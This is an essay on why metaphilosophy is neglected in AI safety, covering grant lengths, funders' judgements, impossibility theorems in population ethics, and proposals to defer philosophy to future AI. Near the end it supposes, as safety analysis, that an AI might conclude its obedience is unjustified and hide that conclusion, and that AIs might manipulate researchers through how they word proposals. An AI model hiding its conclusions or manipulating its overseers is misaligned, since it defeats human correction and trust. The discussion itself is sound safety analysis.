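In AI safety, funding on such long terms is rare. The table compares the lengths of several kinds of support.

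| Support | Length |
|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | 10 to 12 weeks, then up to 12 months |
| Coefficient Giving planning grant for a new research agenda | 3 or 6 months |
| Open Philanthropy grant for a single project | 6 months to 2 years |
| Schmidt Sciences project | 1 to 3 years |
| Howard Hughes investigator in the 1990s | 5 years, usually renewed at least once |

Dai thinks solving metaphilosophy may take several decades. A researcher with one year of funding would sensibly choose a part of it that they could write a paper on within the year, or another subject if there is no such part.

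The study doesn't show that long grants would work as well for metaphilosophy, because they help most when somebody can eventually recognise success. The biologists were free to choose their questions, but they could still learn from experiments when they were wrong, and after five years the institute could ask other biologists whether the work was any good. If a funder gave ten metaphilosophers five years each, it might get one excellent theory and nine bad ones and not know whose grant to renew.

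Recognition can also come too late to help a career. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, in *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), examined research articles published in 2001 across all scientific fields. They scored each paper's novelty by counting the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs with little in common, and called the top 1 percent in each field highly novel. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their field over the first three years, but more likely to be over 15 years. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, whose recent papers get fewer citations on average.

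A paper on metaphilosophy for AI would probably count as novel by this measure, since few people cite a philosophy journal and a machine learning journal together, so its author could expect to wait for citations. A MATS fellowship and its extension together last about 15 months at most. An employer who judged researchers by citations soon afterwards would tend to pass over the author, even if the paper later became famous.

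This comparison also has limits. Most highly novel papers never become hits, so a lack of early recognition is no sign of quality. The study also measured recognition that eventually came, mostly in fields where later researchers could build on a result and see whether it worked. Philosophers still disagree about some arguments after two thousand years, so good work in metaphilosophy may never be recognized, even late.

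### Do funders think the returns are low?

Even if all of this is true, the funders could still be right. Perhaps careers in metaphilosophy don't exist because funders looked at the subject and expected little from it. In that case, the weak incentives would be a result of the subject's low value rather than the cause of its neglect.

No major funder seems to have published an assessment of metaphilosophy, but Coefficient Giving has assessed a neighbouring subject, foundational research on agency. This covers questions such as how to recognise an agent and which kinds of superintelligent mind would remain stable when they reflect on themselves. Coefficient Giving included the subject in its 2025 call for proposals, but set a high bar and advised people who had another option to choose that instead. It explained that the topic has had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability",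 and that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

The first reason is that the funder, which has watched the field for about a decade, judges the work to have low returns. That judgement would apply at least as strongly to metaphilosophy, which is more abstract than the study of agents and has even less contact with experiments. If it is right, most people would work on something else even if the rewards were fair. The second reason, a shortage of expert judges, concerns the funder rather than the work, so it suggests that fairer rewards could draw more people in.

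The two reasons also weaken each other. If the funder can't reliably recognise useful work on agency, some of the progress it thinks is missing may have happened unnoticed. The funder can still see that little of this research has influenced how anyone builds or tests AI. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but a weaker one than if expert reviewers had examined the results and found them worthless.

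Some of Open Philanthropy's other conditions are hard to meet for reasons that have little to do with the value of the research. It wanted applicants for agency research to have a strong record of progress in philosophically challenging areas, and preferred proposals with some connection to experiments. Recent PhD graduates rarely have such a record, and if hiring committees reward confidence, the record they do have may be poor evidence of progress. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its list of 21 research areas leaned towards what its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to identify the objectively most important directions, so metaphilosophy's absence from the list is weak evidence that anyone considered and rejected it.

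Money may not have been the main limit either. Open Philanthropy was prepared to spend substantially more than $40 million if it received enough good applications. Nobody has reported how many people have applied to these funders with a project on metaphilosophy. If the number is close to zero, the funders have hardly had a chance to undervalue such work. Ord's explanation would then account for more of the shortage. He suggests that philosophers don't know about the questions or don't believe anyone wants the answers.

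One large funder did look for neglected areas. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund backed by several governments, companies and charities. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the organisers deliberately chose areas they think the AI safety community underrates. The eleven areas include cryptography, computational complexity, game theory and cognitive science, but not philosophy.

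UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with a total of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. Two of the winners, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are economists who work on the theory of how rules and incentives shape behaviour. They and their colleagues will apply that theory to the control of AI.

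This complicates the idea that funders favour empirical machine learning. Complexity theorists don't run experiments on models, yet a government fund made a special effort to attract them. Like empirical research, their work has an accepted way of checking results, because a reviewer who doubts a theorem can read the proof. Much of the money in AI safety seems to go to work that people can check by experiment or proof, and metaphilosophy has no experiments or proofs to check.

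The Alignment Project also had a narrower purpose than AI safety as a whole. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives it the goals of stopping AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security and designing systems that don't attempt such actions. An AI that builds the wrong one of two peaceful worlds around a distant star doesn't obviously fall under either goal. The omission of philosophy is therefore evidence about the job of a national security institute, and only weak evidence about whether philosophy is worth funding. In any case, the philosopher can't apply at the moment. The institute had planned to reopen applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme that year is unlikely, though other academic grants should follow.

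Funders also need feedback to make good judgements. The head of a group that campaigned for AI regulation argued in 2025 that people who give out money in AI safety can hardly learn from their mistakes. A charity that pays for malaria nets can count cases of malaria, but nobody can observe how much a governance paper reduced the chance of a catastrophe. The critic had depended on such donors, so wasn't neutral, and was discussing governance rather than technical research. But useful feedback is even harder to get in metaphilosophy. The proposed remedy, a written scoring system tied as far as possible to measurable results, would probably hurt metaphilosophers, because they would score close to zero on anything measurable.

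A funder who shares these doubts could still learn more for little money. At the MATS stipend rate, three months of one person's time costs $19,200, which is enough for a philosopher to write down a manageable part of the problem and show it to critics. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving was willing to pay for this sort of planning under another heading, which covered completely new ways to align superintelligence. But applicants there had to propose technical research and make a strong case that its central problems were tractable, with some opportunity for real-world feedback. A metaphilosopher would therefore have had to show in advance much of what the three months were meant to find out.

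## Is the problem unsolvable?

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who told Dai about Parfit, now uses ideas from decision theory to design and train safer AI agents. He agrees that the questions on Dai's list are very important but thinks they are also very intractable.

He pointed out in October 2025 that academic philosophers already discuss many of these questions, including what counts as correct philosophical reasoning. Even someone who does a book's worth of work on one question usually remains unsure of the answer. Most philosophers offer a best guess on the big question and are confident only about small points, such as a fatal flaw in one version of a theory.

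An author who does become confident then meets critics with different basic intuitions. Parfit's ethics relied on the idea of a normative reason, a consideration that really counts in favour of doing something. According to Thornley, the eminent moral philosopher Bernard Williams didn't have that concept, and nothing Parfit could say would give it to him. In a few areas, such as population ethics, philosophers have proved that every answer has some unpleasant implication. Thornley suspects that the same is true of many other questions.

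People who say that metaphilosophy is unsolvable could mean at least four things:

1. There is no correct way to do philosophy.
2. There is a correct way, but humans can't find it.
3. Humans could find it, but not before they need it.
4. Somebody could find it in time, but couldn't convince others.

Most of Thornley's argument is about time and persuasion, but the proofs might seem to show that there is nothing correct to find.

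### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, looked at theories that rank populations only by how well off the people in them are. The total view, the average view and critical-level views are all of this kind. He proved that no such theory can meet all of these conditions:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
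- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- **Limited priority for the worst off.** For some number *n*, adding *n* people with excellent lives and one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
- **No repugnant conclusion.** It isn't true that for any population of very happy people, some population with lives barely worth living would be better.
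- **No sadistic conclusion.** If the existing people are unaffected, adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good ones.
- **No anti-egalitarian conclusion.** A population in which everyone is equally well off is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

The total view leads to the repugnant conclusion, which is also why the world of a trillion people at level 2 is better on that view. The average view leads to the sadistic conclusion. Suppose the AI has built the small world, where 10 billion people live at level 80. Adding a billion people at level 60 would lower the average to about 78, but adding one person at level −50 would leave it almost exactly at 80. On the average view, it is therefore better to add one person with a terrible life than a billion happy people.

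A critical-level view can block the repugnant conclusion if its threshold is above the welfare level of any life barely worth living. If the threshold is 10, adding 100 people at level 2 counts as −800 and adding one person at level −50 counts as −60, so adding the one person with a terrible life is also better on this view.

So either at least one of the six conditions is false or wellbeing isn't all that matters. Adding other values doesn't help much, because the same problem recurs when you compare populations that are alike in every other respect. But the theorem doesn't rule out a correct theory. If the total view is true, for instance, then so is the repugnant conclusion, and most people are wrong to reject it.

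However, accepting the repugnant conclusion isn't enough to escape the difficulty. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) proves a theorem that replaces the ban on that conclusion with a condition that is harder to give up. Roughly, the condition forbids ranking a world with many people in misery above a world of very happy people just because the first world also has enough lives barely worth living.

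Some philosophers respond more technically, by denying these proofs' assumption that you can get from a wonderful life to a terrible one in a finite number of slight steps. They can then say that no number of lives barely worth living adds up to one excellent life, just as a word starting with B comes after every word starting with A in a dictionary, whatever letters follow. Thornley argues against such theories without relying on this assumption. Even if there are gaps between levels of wellbeing, you can raise the probability of the worse level a little at a time, so expected wellbeing still changes in small steps.

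These results concern one branch of ethics, and Thornley extends them to other questions only by analogy. They are also among philosophy's clearest findings, since anybody can check the proofs. But people can't agree on which condition to drop. The choice depends on how far to trust each intuition, which is the kind of thing a theory of philosophical reasoning should explain.

### How much progress do philosophers make?

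In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the philosopher David Chalmers measures a field's progress by how far its experts come to agree on the truth about its big questions. By this standard, he thinks philosophers have done much worse than mathematicians and natural scientists. When he wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, and partly solved seven more. Philosophers haven't reached general agreement on any of the philosophical problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book.

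In a 2009 survey of philosophers at leading departments, only one of the 30 questions had an answer with more than 80 percent support. The answer was that there is an external world and we can know about it. On 23 of the questions, the most popular answer had less than 60 percent.

Chalmers thinks this happens because nearly every argument for a strong philosophical conclusion has a premise that opponents can deny with little consequence. A philosopher can accept the repugnant conclusion and keep his job and reputation, whereas colleagues wouldn't take a chemist seriously if she denied a well-replicated result. Arguments do eliminate the bad versions of a theory, but its defenders then propose better ones, and the disagreement becomes more sophisticated.

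A larger survey of 1,785 philosophers in 2020 found much the same. On metaethics, the study of what ethical claims are about, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are objectively true, and 26 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. People who had also answered in 2009 had rarely changed their minds, and support for most views among them had shifted by less than 2 percentage points.

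Philosophers also disagree about method. In the 2020 survey, half counted reliance on intuitions among the most useful or important methods, while 29 percent rejected it. Thirty-three percent favoured experiments on people's philosophical judgements and 36 percent opposed them.

The answers on Newcomb's problem are harder to interpret. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online post that breaks the answers down by specialism, 39 percent of philosophers would take both boxes and 31 percent only the closed one. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73 percent would take both and 21 percent only the closed one. The people who know the problem best therefore agree with one another much more than other philosophers do, and most of them choose the answer Dai considers a mistake. They may have studied the arguments and found the truth, or the field may attract people who already favour two boxes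 or teach its students to favour them. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". The percentages can't show who is right, and they would be no more informative if they were reversed.

Agreement is therefore a poor measure of progress, since either can occur without the other. In *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, Dellsen, Lawler and Norton draw a related distinction between making progress and being able to tell that it has happened.

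Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, is more optimistic. He argues that philosophers have solved some of their most famous problems as they were originally stated. Descartes's argument that the mind can't be physical required a complete and clear idea of what matter is. He thought he had one, because he believed that matter was just extension in space. Later scientists and philosophers decided that matter is something that fills space, and that what it is remains an open question, so Descartes's argument fails. Similarly, Hume argued that it is irrational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that every emerald anyone has seen is green. Stoljar says this assumed that good evidence has to guarantee its conclusion, which hardly any philosopher now believes.

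People still argue about the mind and induction, but Stoljar replies that they are arguing about successor problems, as happens in every field. A historian who finds out what caused the Second World War has learned something, even if she then asks what caused the First. Stoljar also denies that rejecting an assumption is merely negative progress. Both old problems consist of three plausible claims that can't all be true, so any solution has to reject one.

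A published reply with the same main title, *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence and that some disputes about the mind are essentially the same as in the 17th century. The worry behind the debate persists. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) raises the possibility that academic philosophy is "somewhat absurd", given how few people read the narrow papers that philosophers spend years on.

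Stoljar and Chalmers disagree less than it seems. Chalmers accepts that philosophers know far more than they used to about which theories fail and what each one commits you to. That knowledge would be of some use to the AI at its distant star, because it could avoid refuted theories. But several theories would remain, and the AI would build a different world depending on which one it followed.

Chalmers's evidence on new methods is more worrying for metaphilosophy. Over the last century or so, philosophers have developed or refined many methods, including formal logic, the analysis of ordinary language and experiments on people's judgements. All of these produced new insights, but none led to agreement on the big questions. Dai could reply that these were extra tools, and that nobody worked out what makes a philosophical argument good in general. But supporters of each new method could have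 said something similar about the methods before it.

### Is there a subject here at all?

Connor Leahy wasn't sure there was any problem to solve. In the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he called the concept "hopelessly broad", because you reach it by thinking hard enough about anything. In his experience, people who use a category that contains everything are usually confused. Another commenter compared the concept to the idea that the universe is a simulation, which you can't predict anything from if you state it so generally that no evidence could count against it.

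That is a serious fault in a theory, but a very broad subject can still contain narrow questions. One is how much people should trust their reaction to a population they can't picture, and somebody could make progress on it without a theory of everything.

Breadth is a bigger problem for a research plan. The reader who worried about scope in 2026 thought the full project would probably need superintelligent AI, if it was possible at all. He expected that getting 80 or 90 percent of the future's value, through politics as well as philosophy, would be much easier than getting all of it. He didn't say where those figures came from, but if they are about right, a much smaller project might be enough.

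Vanessa Kosoy, who wants a mathematical theory of agents, doubts that philosophy is a natural category. She thinks it consists of whatever subjects still lack agreed criteria for success, and they may lack them for different and partly accidental reasons. This is close to Dai's definition of philosophy, but she draws a different conclusion from it. If Kosoy is right, looking for a single theory of philosophical reasoning could be a mistake, like looking for one treatment for all the diseases doctors can't cure.

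Kosoy would start with agents and then model how they reason about particular philosophical questions. For example, a person might try to put a vague sense of their values into exact words. She sees this as translating from a private language into a public one, and thinks a theory of how agents learn languages could describe it. Each such model would solve a special case of metaphilosophy. Kosoy also noted that starting with metaphilosophy doesn't avoid the need for a philosophical method, because working on metaphilosophy already requires one.

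Another commenter didn't think this circle was vicious. Programmers often use an early version of a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, to build a better version. Philosophers could similarly use a rough theory of good reasoning to develop a better one. But programmers soon notice when a compiler produces broken code, whereas philosophers could carry a bad rule from one version to the next for a long time.

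Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is much like other sciences would make the problem look less mysterious. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he goes through the supposed differences and argues that, in each case, people have misdescribed philosophy or the sciences, or exaggerated a small difference. He thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, some of them mediocre, rather than through the visions of a few geniuses. If he is right, many AIs could work on small philosophical questions in parallel.

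Dai asked how Williamson would explain the obvious lack of any description of philosophical reasoning remotely like those we have for mathematics and science. Logic and set theory describe mathematical reasoning, and the idea that impressed Dai at about 20, of favouring hypotheses that a short program can express, describes scientific reasoning, though both descriptions are far from perfect. Another reader added that a geometer can define a point and move on, while a philosopher has to question her categories while using them. The post's author wasn't convinced, because scientists also have to use words and concepts that might mislead them.

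Williamson might say that historians find things out without a formal theory of history. That is a fair reply to the claim that philosophy can't progress, but it doesn't give an AI developer a way to check a philosophical argument. And if he is right that philosophers already use roughly the right methods, metaphilosophers have less to discover.

### If no method is correct

Leahy suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that perhaps people just make things up based on their background and prior beliefs. Dai said he had considered this possibility too and wished more people would study it. Leahy still thinks some philosophy is better than other philosophy, and he compares it to training neural networks. Engineers find that some training methods work better than others on the problems they care about, though he assumes that none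 is best for every problem.

One commenter replied that this makes the work more urgent. A capable AI might discover the correct method if there is one, but if there isn't, people have to decide which methods they endorse, and they should do so before handing important decisions to something smarter than they are. Another commenter pointed out that a powerful AI could have almost any final goals, and that its starting probabilities and way of making decisions may vary just as widely. If its standards for good philosophy can vary this much too, developers have to give it the standards they want, because it won't acquire them by default.

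If no method is correct, an AI could favour simplicity and build the large world, or trust strong intuitions and build the small one, without making a mistake. Its choice would then depend on how somebody trained it, perhaps without thinking about population ethics. People could still ask an AI to help them work out what they endorse, but they couldn't expect it to look up the answer.

Leahy called this a reasonable position, though he thought gaining time through regulation had to come first.

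If no correct method existed, fair rewards would still include pay for comparing the available methods and explaining what each would lead to, though they wouldn't persuade anyone to look for a correct one. Someone who could show that there is no correct method would also deserve a good salary, since companies might otherwise train an AI to find one and believe whatever it produced.

### Too hard, too slow or too unconvincing

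The philosophers Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen think humans aren't clever enough to answer the big philosophical questions. Chalmers reports van Inwagen's argument, which starts from the minimum level of intelligence needed to answer them. If humans were far above that level, they would have made more progress by now. It would be a coincidence if they were exactly at it, so they are probably below it.

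Chalmers answers that the same coincidence seems to have happened in science and mathematics, where humans are just barely clever enough to answer a vast range of questions. Evolution doesn't settle the matter either, because our ancestors didn't need to be good at philosophy or abstract mathematics to survive, yet humans can do abstract mathematics.

He concludes that nobody has strong reasons for either view, and that philosophers may as well assume they can succeed. This is reasonable advice for someone who will do philosophy anyway, but a funder has other projects to choose from, so she needs to know how likely success is.

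If humans can't solve metaphilosophy, rewarding the work fairly would change nothing. This is the clearest case in which researchers' staying away reflects the low value of the work. But someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that humans aren't clever enough should only halve their estimate of the work's expected value, and a factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

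Running out of time is different from the problem being unsolvable, because the deadline can move. One reader of Thornley's argument said that if the questions are this hard, people should slow AI development. Thornley agreed that the difficulty would be a reason to slow down if solving the questions before AI transforms the world would make the future much better. He doubts it would, mainly because he expects future AIs to help with the questions. Bentham's Bulldog has similar hopes.

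How long the work takes also depends on how many people do it. If it needs 200 person-years, five full-time people would take 40 years and 50 would take four. Real research doesn't divide up this neatly, because some ideas have to wait for others and a group of 50 philosophers might spend much of its time on disagreements. Even so, people who avoid metaphilosophy because it is too slow are partly responding to how few others work on it. Fair rewards would help with the delay caused by this shortage of people, but not with the delay caused by waiting for ideas.

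Parfit's experience may be a misleading guide to how hard it is to convince people, because he was arguing with philosophers who had defended their own views for years. Chalmers thinks he and Andy Clark persuaded more people that things outside the head can be part of the mind than he persuaded that the mind isn't physical, because fewer people had firm views on the first question. Most AI developers probably have no firm view on how much weight an intuition deserves, so they might be easier to convince than Bernard Williams, but it could be just as easy to convince them of something false.

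A solution that doesn't convince developers is worth less to them, as is any result they can't judge. But the problem is mostly the audience's limited ability to judge solutions, which funders can help fix by paying for better judges.

### What is a 1 percent chance worth?

Although Dai thinks a breakthrough in metaphilosophy is unlikely, he has suggested that people with unusual talent for it might still try. A reader asked why he didn't say the same about metaethics. Dai answered that people have already put much more work into metaethics, so there is less chance of finding an easy idea that everyone else missed.

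This is a reason to think the chance isn't zero. Its strength depends on whether the many failed attempts to improve philosophical method count as work on metaphilosophy.

Suppose ten people work on metaphilosophy for ten years with a 1 percent chance of success, and success would raise the chance of a good future by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.1 percentage points. If the same people would be certain to add 0.02 points by doing empirical safety research instead, metaphilosophy is five times as valuable, and it remains more valuable as long as its chance of success is above 0.2 percent.

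None of these numbers comes from data. In a discussion of similar estimates, Thornley said that any such calculation has to be "a little vibes-based", because there is little evidence about how much a given project reduces the risk of catastrophe. Hardly anyone can tell a 1 percent chance of solving metaphilosophy from a 0.1 percent chance, but at 0.1 percent the same ten people would do twice as much good in empirical research. The 10 points are just as uncertain, and anyone can make their preferred project come out ahead by assuming a large enough benefit.

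Projects that look like good long shots are also likely to be overrated. Suppose a funder considers about 100 projects. One has a 1 percent chance of success and the rest have a 0.01 percent chance. She recognises the good one but also mistakes a tenth of the others for good ones. She now has about 11 projects that all seem to have a 1 percent chance, but their average chance is only 0.1 percent.

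A 1 percent chance can be worth acting on, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The trouble is that insurers can estimate the risk of fire from records of past fires, but nobody has similar records for estimating the chance of solving metaphilosophy.

The funder could try to get better evidence by paying for a short trial of each of the 11 projects. If the good one has a 50 percent chance of producing a promising early result, and each bad one has a 5 percent chance, a project with a promising result is about as likely to be good as bad. Such a project's average chance of success is about 0.5 percent, which is enough to beat empirical research. But if philosophers are so good at making dead ends look promising that 40 percent of the bad projects produce promising results, the average is only about 0.12 percent, and she should spend the money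 on something else.

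## Can the problem wait for better AI?

Deferral means leaving philosophical questions until more capable AI can help with them. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai described four people who know the case for working on metaphilosophy but do other things. Two of them seem to rely on deferral. Person A expects the first advanced AI to gain a big lead and, if it behaves well, to leave philosophy to uploads (digital copies of human minds). Person B thinks an unpublished idea of their own will make AI philosophically competent without much trouble. Persons C and D work mainly on other parts of AI safety.

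A and B could turn down even a generous salary to work on metaphilosophy because they think the problem will be easy to solve later or that somebody better placed will solve it. Low pay and lack of prestige therefore don't explain why they stay away. Dai doesn't give C's reasons, and D's are about D's own talents. Four people are too few to show how common deferral is.

A big attraction of Person A's plan is that nobody has to explain to a machine what good philosophy is. A thousand uploads that each think 100 times as fast as a human could do 100,000 years of philosophy in one calendar year. But the plan requires that the lead is real, the AI behaves well, uploading works soon, and the uploads are left in peace to think. If each of these has an independent 70 percent chance, the plan has a 24 percent chance. The big lead also looks less likely now than it did in 2023, since several companies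 have models of similar ability. And the uploads would start with the methods philosophers already have, so they might just reach the same kinds of disagreement sooner.

A's and B's plans at least rely on different things. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of working, there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one worked. However, nobody else can check B's idea until B publishes it. Dai concluded that this was a long way from "humanity has got this handled".

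### Survival first

Connor Leahy thought metaphilosophy could wait because people first had to prevent extinction, a reason that doesn't depend on AI ever becoming good at philosophy. In the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he called the subject "important, but not (as) urgent". He expected everyone to die unless people made very rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, and he thought a really good future required surviving the next five years. He also thought that with a few more decades, people could make steady progress on institutions, coordination and metaphilosophy together.

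Dai replied that extinction isn't the worst thing that could happen. Selfishly, he was a bit more scared of surviving in a dystopia run by a superintelligence that was aligned only in some narrow technical sense, though he was less sure which was worse from an impartial point of view. Leahy thought futures full of suffering were extremely unlikely. He thought much of the risk comes from trying to maximise some idea of the good, and that ordinary decent values, which aim for "good enough", would remove most of it. By that standard, either world around the distant star might be good enough, since everyone in both has a life worth living.

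Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, is expected to achieve 30 percent of the future's potential value. The expected value is then 15 percent of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival by 10 points adds 3 points to the expected value, while raising the quality of the future by 10 points adds 5. If the chance of survival were only 10 percent, the same improvements would add 3 points and 1 point. So Leahy's ranking makes sense for someone as pessimistic as he was, but someone more optimistic about survival has more reason to worry about what comes afterwards.

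Extinction is permanent, but if humanity survives, it can work on philosophy later. This is a strong argument for working on survival first if the important philosophical choices will still be open afterwards.

### A map of every argument

Elliott Thornley, who thinks Dai's questions are important but very hard, is hopeful about waiting. If developers manage to align AI, he expects the result to be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it would try to act on. People could then ask it to map out a whole debate. For each question, it would list the possible views and explain why they are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. It would give the most serious objections to each view, the replies, the objections to the replies, and so on.

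Thornley thinks philosophy has been slow because a philosopher spends a lifetime filling in one small part of this map. Later philosophers can't fully trust that part, because people make mistakes and checking an argument takes nearly as long as producing it. AI assistants that worked quickly and made few errors would help a lot. In population ethics, for example, they might find every combination of plausible conditions that no theory can satisfy. Human philosophers have proved a handful of such results.

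Dai answered that the tree of arguments grows exponentially, and nobody knows how far they must expand it to solve a given problem. Suppose a question has three possible views, each view meets four objections, each objection meets four replies, and so on. After five rounds the tree has about 4,000 entries, which would take 68 hours to read at one a minute. After ten rounds it has about 4.2 million, which would take 35 years of full-time work at the same rate.

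The assistant could keep only the best two responses at each point, which would reduce the ten-round tree to about 6,100 entries, or roughly 100 hours of reading. But the reader would see only about one entry in 700, chosen by the assistant, and choosing well takes the philosophical judgement that the assistant was supposed to leave to humans. The reader could check a random sample of the discarded entries. If a tenth of them were important, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include one, but it would almost certainly miss a single decisive argument among four million.

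Dai also worried that a bigger map may not bring agreement, since philosophers who have read the same papers still reach different conclusions. Dai's other worry was that if AI also speeds up technology, people will face urgent questions about how to use that technology safely. A government with a week to decide how to divide up the solar system, for example, won't spend 100 hours reading, and many people will be tempted to let the AI answer.

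Thornley's assistant would still be worth having. Many objections repeat one another, so a good map might be much smaller than these numbers suggest, and it would eliminate many bad arguments. It would help least where philosophers already understand the options and disagree about which unpleasant implication to accept.

### How AI might become good at philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that it's possible to build AIs that can answer the big moral questions correctly. The chance that such AIs arrive in time and that people listen to them must be lower, since the estimate covers only whether they are ever possible. Bentham's Bulldog also makes the more modest claim that even AIs that don't find the right answers will probably get closer to them than humans do.

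One reason for this optimism is that philosophers mostly don't need laboratories, so AIs could make progress without waiting for slow experiments. Another is that people already know things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass permanently out of sight. Humans also gained some philosophical insight even though evolution selected them for reproduction, and AI developers could aim for such insight directly. With many advanced AIs, there would also be plenty of spare thinking time for developing better methods.

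Bentham's Bulldog considers several ways this could happen. In the least ambitious, developers keep improving today's kind of model until it resembles an extremely sharp philosopher. Such a model would give people sensible advice, but they would probably still lose most of the future's potential value, because sharp philosophers are far from agreeing.

A second possibility is that any superintelligent AI will be good at philosophy by default. The AI researcher known as Davidad has a similar view about ethics. In *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether "good" is a natural concept that any capable mind would find, he suggests that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models grasped what it means to be good, rather than just copying human values. He used to think that AI could become strategically brilliant without improving morally. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that an AI might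 reflect until its beliefs are perfectly consistent and still be wrong because it started from the wrong intuitions.

The third way is an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not their conclusions, and developers use the grades to train better AIs. Those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if people can recognise philosophy that is better than their own, which they often can. For example, many people who couldn't have written Parfit's books can see that he was a great philosopher.

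Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the author for Forethought, doubted that this kind of repeated self-grading works well enough. They also discussed whether anyone could tell if an AI had become superhuman at philosophy. A mistake in the first set of grades could be passed on to every later generation of AI. For instance, if human graders mark down conclusions that strike them as weird, each generation may learn to avoid them, including any that are true. If graders instead score only skill, they might give the same marks to the best possible follower of Kant and the best possible utilitarian, even though the two disagree.

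The last route is Carl Shulman's proposal to find out which rules of reasoning work best on verifiable questions and use them on the rest. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising route, and suggests combining all these approaches and trusting AI where they agree. Agreement between independent methods would be reassuring, but AIs that learned from the same human writing could agree because they share its mistakes.

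### What Carlsmith would leave until later

Carlsmith denies that anyone has to solve these questions now, so he asks only that people take the next few steps well. He is interested in philosophy mainly as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which advanced AIs will have to do all the time. For example, someone might train a model to be honest in ordinary conversations and then use it to negotiate on behalf of a million people at once. There may be no objectively correct way to extend the concept of honesty that far, so he wants AIs to do it as humans would endorse on reflection.

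He suggests that developers first build AIs that don't turn on people, and use them for tasks that don't require very human-like judgement. Those AIs could then help work out how to handle the more delicate questions, perhaps by building AIs that reason more as humans do or by creating uploads. The first stage doesn't need subtle philosophy, because people can see without a theory of ethics that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Many philosophical mistakes are also survivable, since people probably make and survive them every day.

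Manipulation is his main exception. People have only a rough idea of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and advanced AIs will be able to predict how humans respond to them far better than any advertiser can. Normally, an AI that is unsure about something can ask. But suppose it can tell that people will approve a plan if it is described one way and reject it if it is described another way. If the AI asks them whether choosing the description they would approve is manipulation, their answer will also depend on how it words the question.

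This problem can't wait for the second stage, because the researchers who are supposed to get help from AI then will be talking to AIs throughout the first stage. If those AIs manipulate them, the researchers may approve a bad solution and feel sure it is good.

Carlsmith also wants some work to begin now. He suggests collecting examples of excellent human reasoning that applies a principle to a new situation on the spot, and watching how AIs revise their ethical views when allowed to reflect in a contained setting. Most of this is empirical safety research on philosophical competence. A metaphilosopher in Dai's sense would have little to do in the early stages, except perhaps on manipulation.

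### Can an AI be both obedient and wise?

Thornley and Carlsmith both hope for AIs that are safe and good at philosophy. Dai has come to suspect that these two aims conflict. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so an AI that is good at philosophy should be unsure too, and then it can't be certain that it ought to do what humans want. If there are objective moral truths, perhaps it should follow those when humans get them wrong. If an agent's real values are whatever it would endorse after long reflection, the AI's may differ from ours.

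Training an AI to be reliably aligned might therefore push it away from good philosophy. It might adopt a convenient view, such as that there are no moral truths, because then obeying humans can't be a mistake. It might accept moral uncertainty in general but avoid applying it to itself. In the worst case, it would decide that its obedience is unjustified and hide that conclusion. Corrigible AI has a similar difficulty, because it has to accept correction from people it may know are wrong about something very important.

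Dai said he had only recently thought of this and was unsure how much weight to give it. One reader suggested dividing the work among three systems. One could do philosophical research without any sense that the results apply to itself, another could use the results to plan on behalf of people, and a third could just follow instructions. This might avoid most of the conflict. But somebody still has to judge the research system's work, and if humans do that, their ability to recognise a good argument limits how useful the system can be.

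There is a little evidence on whether training has this effect. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) worried that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, they tested how well models judge philosophical arguments and found that newer and more generally capable models were usually better. So other improvements have so far made up for any harm from safety training. But the arguments were about topics such as ethics and voting, and Dai expects the distortion to be worst when an AI thinks about its own values.

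### How well do models reason about philosophy now?

In a June 2026 interview, Forethought and Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Some people are already impressed by models' philosophical ability. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* predicts that a leading model will almost certainly give a more sophisticated answer to a moral problem than most people would. In an interview recorded in February 2026, Will MacAskill and Rob Wiblin discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. But models may do much better than most people and still make mistakes that a specialist would notice.

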